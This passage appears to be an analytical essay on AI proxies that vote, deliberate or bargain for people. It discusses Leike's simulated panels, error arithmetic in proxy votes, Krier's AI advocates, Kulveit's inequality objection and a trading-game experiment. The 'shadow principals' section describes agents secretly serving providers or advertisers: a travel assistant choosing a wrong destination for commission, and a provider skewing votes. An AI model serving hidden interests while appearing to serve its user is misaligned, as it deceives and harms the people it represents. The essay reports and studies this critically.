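Leike imagines a button beside every ChatGPT answer that users could press to object to the answer. Pressing it would start a simulated panel discussion about whether the answer was appropriate, which the user could read or join. If the panel disagreed with the answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then into ChatGPT's training. He estimated that one dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated deliberation at 2023 prices. He wants people to keep making the important decisions themselves.

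Most people would have no proxy of their own, though anyone could write a description of themselves and see how a copy with that background argues. The people who take part in the recorded discussions therefore have far more influence than everyone else, as Leike acknowledges. He cares most about whether simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones, but this is also the most expensive measure to collect because it requires real panels.

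Leike considers several ways to combine the participants' conclusions. They could talk until they reach a compromise, or hold an ordinary ranked vote. They could also use quadratic voting, in which casting one vote on a question uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. This lets a minority win on the questions it cares about most, but doing so uses up its credits quickly. Quadratic voting is hard to run with people because they can secretly trade votes. Designers can prevent simulated voters from doing this.

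The choice between these methods can decide the result. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, Pearce quotes Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's observation that voting procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs". Leike would rerun the deliberation with other methods and other participants to see whether the answer changes. This would identify the decisions that depend on the method or the participants, but someone would still have to choose a method for them.

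His list of drawbacks includes stereotyping, which Peng and colleagues later measured in their digital twins. He also warns that language models were poor at imitating how people change their minds in a long discussion, and that nobody would be accountable for a bad decision. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further and argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, while using them to strengthen public debate. Leike's panels mostly stay within that limit because they address how chatbots should answer, which companies now decide largely on their own.

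Harder questions would need more capable participants, but people's values tend to change as they become better educated. Leike suggests that we could eventually replace each participant with a much smarter AI that is closely aligned with her. Importing society's values would then reduce to aligning one AI with one person, which is the problem IDA is supposed to solve. But someone would still have to choose a rule for combining the AIs' conclusions, and making the AIs smarter does not make that choice neutral.

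### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose 52% of voters favour a measure, and every proxy gets its principal's view wrong 15% of the time, in either direction. The share of proxies in favour is

0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15 = 0.514

The measure still passes, with 51.4%. Now suppose that only the supporters' proxies make mistakes, again 15% of the time:

0.52 × 0.85 = 0.442

The measure fails, with 44.2% of the vote in favor. The proxies in the second case are more accurate overall, with 7.8% wrong instead of 15%, but all their mistakes shift the result in the same direction.

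More voters make a wrong result less likely only if the proxies' mistakes are independent and balanced. In the first case, chance would reverse the result about 10% of the time in a town of 1,000 voters and practically never in a city of 100,000. In the second case, a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. In a vote this close, a small imbalance can reverse the result. A 4% error rate among the supporters' proxies defeats the measure if the opponents' proxies never err, and an 18% rate defeats it if the opponents' proxies err 15% of the time.

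Some real proxies make mistakes that are biased in one direction, though the bias varies with the model and the data. For example, the twins that Peng and colleagues tested objected to hiring algorithms less than the people they were modeled on did. In a vote on restricting such algorithms, these twins would probably misrepresent supporters of the restriction more often than opponents.

Using several companies' models might not make the errors independent. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx ran a randomised experiment in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading language models. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the six models influenced people in quite similar ways. The article calls this encouraging, because the standard for good influence was how opinions had moved when citizens deliberated with each other. For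 an electorate of proxies, the similarity suggests that different models may lean the same way. But the experiment measured persuasion, and models that persuade alike might still make different mistakes when they predict people's votes.

Amplification could increase the overlap between proxies' errors. If every person's proxy consults assistants that run on the same model, a mistake in that model can affect every proxy, including those that would have been accurate without help.

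The best protection is for officials to ask randomly chosen voters how they would vote themselves and compare the answers with their proxies' votes. In the second case, a sample of 1,000 voters would include about 78 supporters whose proxies had voted against the measure and no opponents whose proxies had voted for it. This would reveal a problem that nobody could detect from the proxies' votes alone. But officials would have to repeat the comparison for every close question, because proxies that lean one way on hiring algorithms may not lean the same way on bus lanes.

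### Advocates that bargain

A simple vote doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose a measure would benefit 52 people by $10 each and cost 48 others $15 each. It passes, although the losses come to $720 and the gains to only $520. If the two sides could bargain, the opponents could pay $13 each to have the measure dropped, and each supporter would receive $12. Everyone would be $2 better off than if it had passed.

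The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, bringing 100 people together, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost far more than $2 each. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI could remove most of these costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he proposes giving each person an AI advocate that learns her preferences and negotiates with other people's advocates.

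In his example, a parent's advocate sets a high price for diesel lorries to use her street because her child has asthma. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the advocates lower their prices to clear the road, because the people they represent want her to get there.

Bargaining starts from somebody's legal rights. If the opponents in the example had the right to block the measure, its supporters would have to offer them at least $720 but would pay at most $520. The measure would still fail, but the supporters would get nothing instead of $624. Krier calls the allocation of these rights a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that wealth distorts prices. For example, a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash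 immediately.

Krier therefore wants markets to settle matters like delivery routes, and equal votes to settle questions of community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. People who cannot afford an advocate would get vouchers to pay for one. But the measure that benefits 52 people passes by vote and fails by bargaining, so whoever chooses between voting and bargaining for a given question may also be choosing the outcome.

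Some owners might also demand absurd sums to accept a new building. To stop them, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer to the developer. He argues that honesty is the best strategy, because exaggerating can prevent a deal and everyone receives a common price anyway. But this holds only for owners whose own figure does not affect the common price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the common price is the highest figure. If the developer is willing to pay $120,000 in total, the third owner can claim $40,000, and each owner will receive $40,000 instead of $30,000. Krier also proposes a recurring tax on the price each owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive.

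Proxy errors matter differently here because advocates have to get the size of a preference right as well as its direction. If the advocates in the first example estimated each opponent's loss at $10 instead of $15, they would offer at most $480. The supporters would refuse, and the measure would go ahead even though it would do more harm than good.

Krier does not think advocates can replace the state, which has to enforce their contracts and protect people from violence. Nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen. Even within markets, easier negotiation has drawbacks. A reader replied to his essay that some frictions carry information, as when a carefully written job application showed real interest, before AI began producing them in bulk. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching and making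 contracts but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They think experiments and data are needed to determine the net effect on welfare.

### When the other side has a better proxy

Jan Kulveit objected in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that companies and governments will want AI representatives too. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over society as AI systems take over the work that gave them that influence. Anyone who assumes that only individuals would have AI representatives has to explain why far richer organisations would go without. Organisations that do have them can pay for more capable ones than individuals can.

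Someone who sues a large company already faces better lawyers, and Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap. Both sides now rely on human brains, so an individual can sometimes outwit a company, but he expects a cheap personal model to lose to a company's best model running with as much computing power as it can use. Even if all the models were equally capable, a company's AIs could share information and follow a single plan, while individuals' AIs would have different goals and might fail to act together.

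Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions, something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He still hopes that personal representatives help at the margin, and prefers a world with them to one where only companies and states are represented.

Krier is more optimistic about coordination. In his account, the AI advocates of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting its emissions. A commenter under Kulveit's post agreed that AI representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators, provided they shared values. So neighbours who all want clean air could quickly agree on a joint demand, but those choosing between a car park, a park and a library would still have to resolve their disagreement before negotiating with a developer.

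Other commenters focused on inequality between people. One had already proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The same commenter feared that without such control, people who started out powerful and let their AIs act recklessly would pull ahead. Another pointed out that equal AIs would not be enough, because people with large fortunes can use strategies that others cannot. Equal representation would therefore need limits on what money can buy outside the parliament. It would also need a trustworthy government to run the parliament.

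The commenter who defended coordination also suggested that people might escape an economy that had no use for them by moving to space colonies, or that AIs which valued human life might look after them as people look after pets. The second suggestion addresses starvation, but people would lose the influence that their representatives were supposed to protect. Another commenter asked why companies would do things that were catastrophic for their shareholders. Shareholders could use their representatives to restrain companies, but people with few or no shares would have little say.

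### Providers with interests of their own

Most people will get a proxy from a company instead of building one. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for model providers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while appearing to serve its user. As agents do more of people's browsing, fewer people will see advertisements on websites, and advertisers may pay AI developers for influence over the agents instead. The travel assistant that chose the wrong Portland to earn a commission would be a simple case of such influence.

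Krier relies on competition to prevent this. If switching costs are close to zero, he expects users to spot and leave agents that exploit them. But a user has to notice the exploitation before she can respond to it. Stocker and Lehr argue that providers may be able to shape an agent's goals in ways its user cannot detect, and that a good agent makes her more dependent and so more vulnerable if it later acts against her interests. People with technical skills and money can customise their agents and protect themselves better, which adds to the inequality that worried Kulveit's commenters.

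In a close vote, a dishonest provider would not need most of the market. Suppose it supplies 30% of the proxies on both sides of the measure that 52% of voters support, and makes 15% of its supporters' proxies vote no. All other proxies are perfect. The measure gets

0.52 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.15) ≈ 0.497

and fails. Only about 2.3% of all proxies voted wrongly. A user who discovered that hers was among them might reasonably put it down to an ordinary mistake, so detecting the manipulation would take a comparison across many users.

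### Experiments with bargaining agents

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how people use AI help when their decisions affect each other. They recruited 324 people to play a trading game in groups of three, and analysed the results of the 243 whose groups completed the session. Each player had chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. On each turn, one player offered a trade and the others accepted or declined, and the game ended after nine turns. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model:

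- The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it.

Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players could not see their choice. The researchers measured each group's gains from trading as a percentage of the maximum possible. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, groups without AI had achieved 53.7%.

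| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the group's share of possible gains, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Players who used the AI for at least one offer | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Players who would choose this help again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

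The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no AI. People therefore preferred the adviser, although only the delegate showed signs of raising the group's gains. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29.4% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach.

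The evidence for the delegate is weaker than the abstract suggests. On its own, a gain of 8.4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.033), but *p* is 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from a different experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to play with or without AI. Time pressure may have made the adviser and coach less useful, because players had 60 seconds to make an offer and the model took more than ten seconds of that time to respond.

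Players who never used the delegate to make offers gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, though this difference could be chance (*p* = 0.16 after correction). If it is real, one person's good agent may improve trades for everybody, which would count against the fear that agents exploit people who don't have them. But the difference may also reflect who chose to play by hand, because players who ignored the adviser saw no such benefit even though the adviser produced about as many valuable trades.

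The players' edits are hard to classify. If the goal is to earn as much as possible, they were mistakes. But people in this game tend to favour cautious, even-handed swaps, which Zhu and colleagues say can build trust in longer relationships. Many players also valued keeping control, and SDM's method would have to decide whether that wish is a preference or a bias. A proxy that treated it as a bias would make its principal richer by doing something she did not want. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate announces each move and goes ahead unless the user vetoes it within a set time.

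The game also fixed the value of every chip for every player, so the delegate never had to work out what its principal wanted, which is the hardest part of representing someone. Zhu and colleagues mention 2025 experiments by Imas and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues that come closer, in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. These experiments showed that this is feasible, but they did not compare different degrees of user control.

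Research on voting has developed similarly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues (2023) and Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) for language models that represent individuals' judgements in collective decisions. The paper itself is about mediation, in which people still speak for themselves and the AI helps them find common ground. Mediation avoids having to predict each person's vote, but it takes up the time that proxies are supposed to save.

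Every player in the trading game had access to the same model, so the experiment could not test Kulveit's objection. Kulveit thinks anyone who hopes for much from AI representatives should be extremely curious about how AIs of unequal ability bargain. His research group, ACS, tried to study this but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Researchers could adapt the trading game to study it by giving one player a stronger model, or letting two players' agents share information, and measuring what the third player loses. To test the proxies as well, they would have to let people trade things they really value and have each agent learn what those things are worth to its principal.
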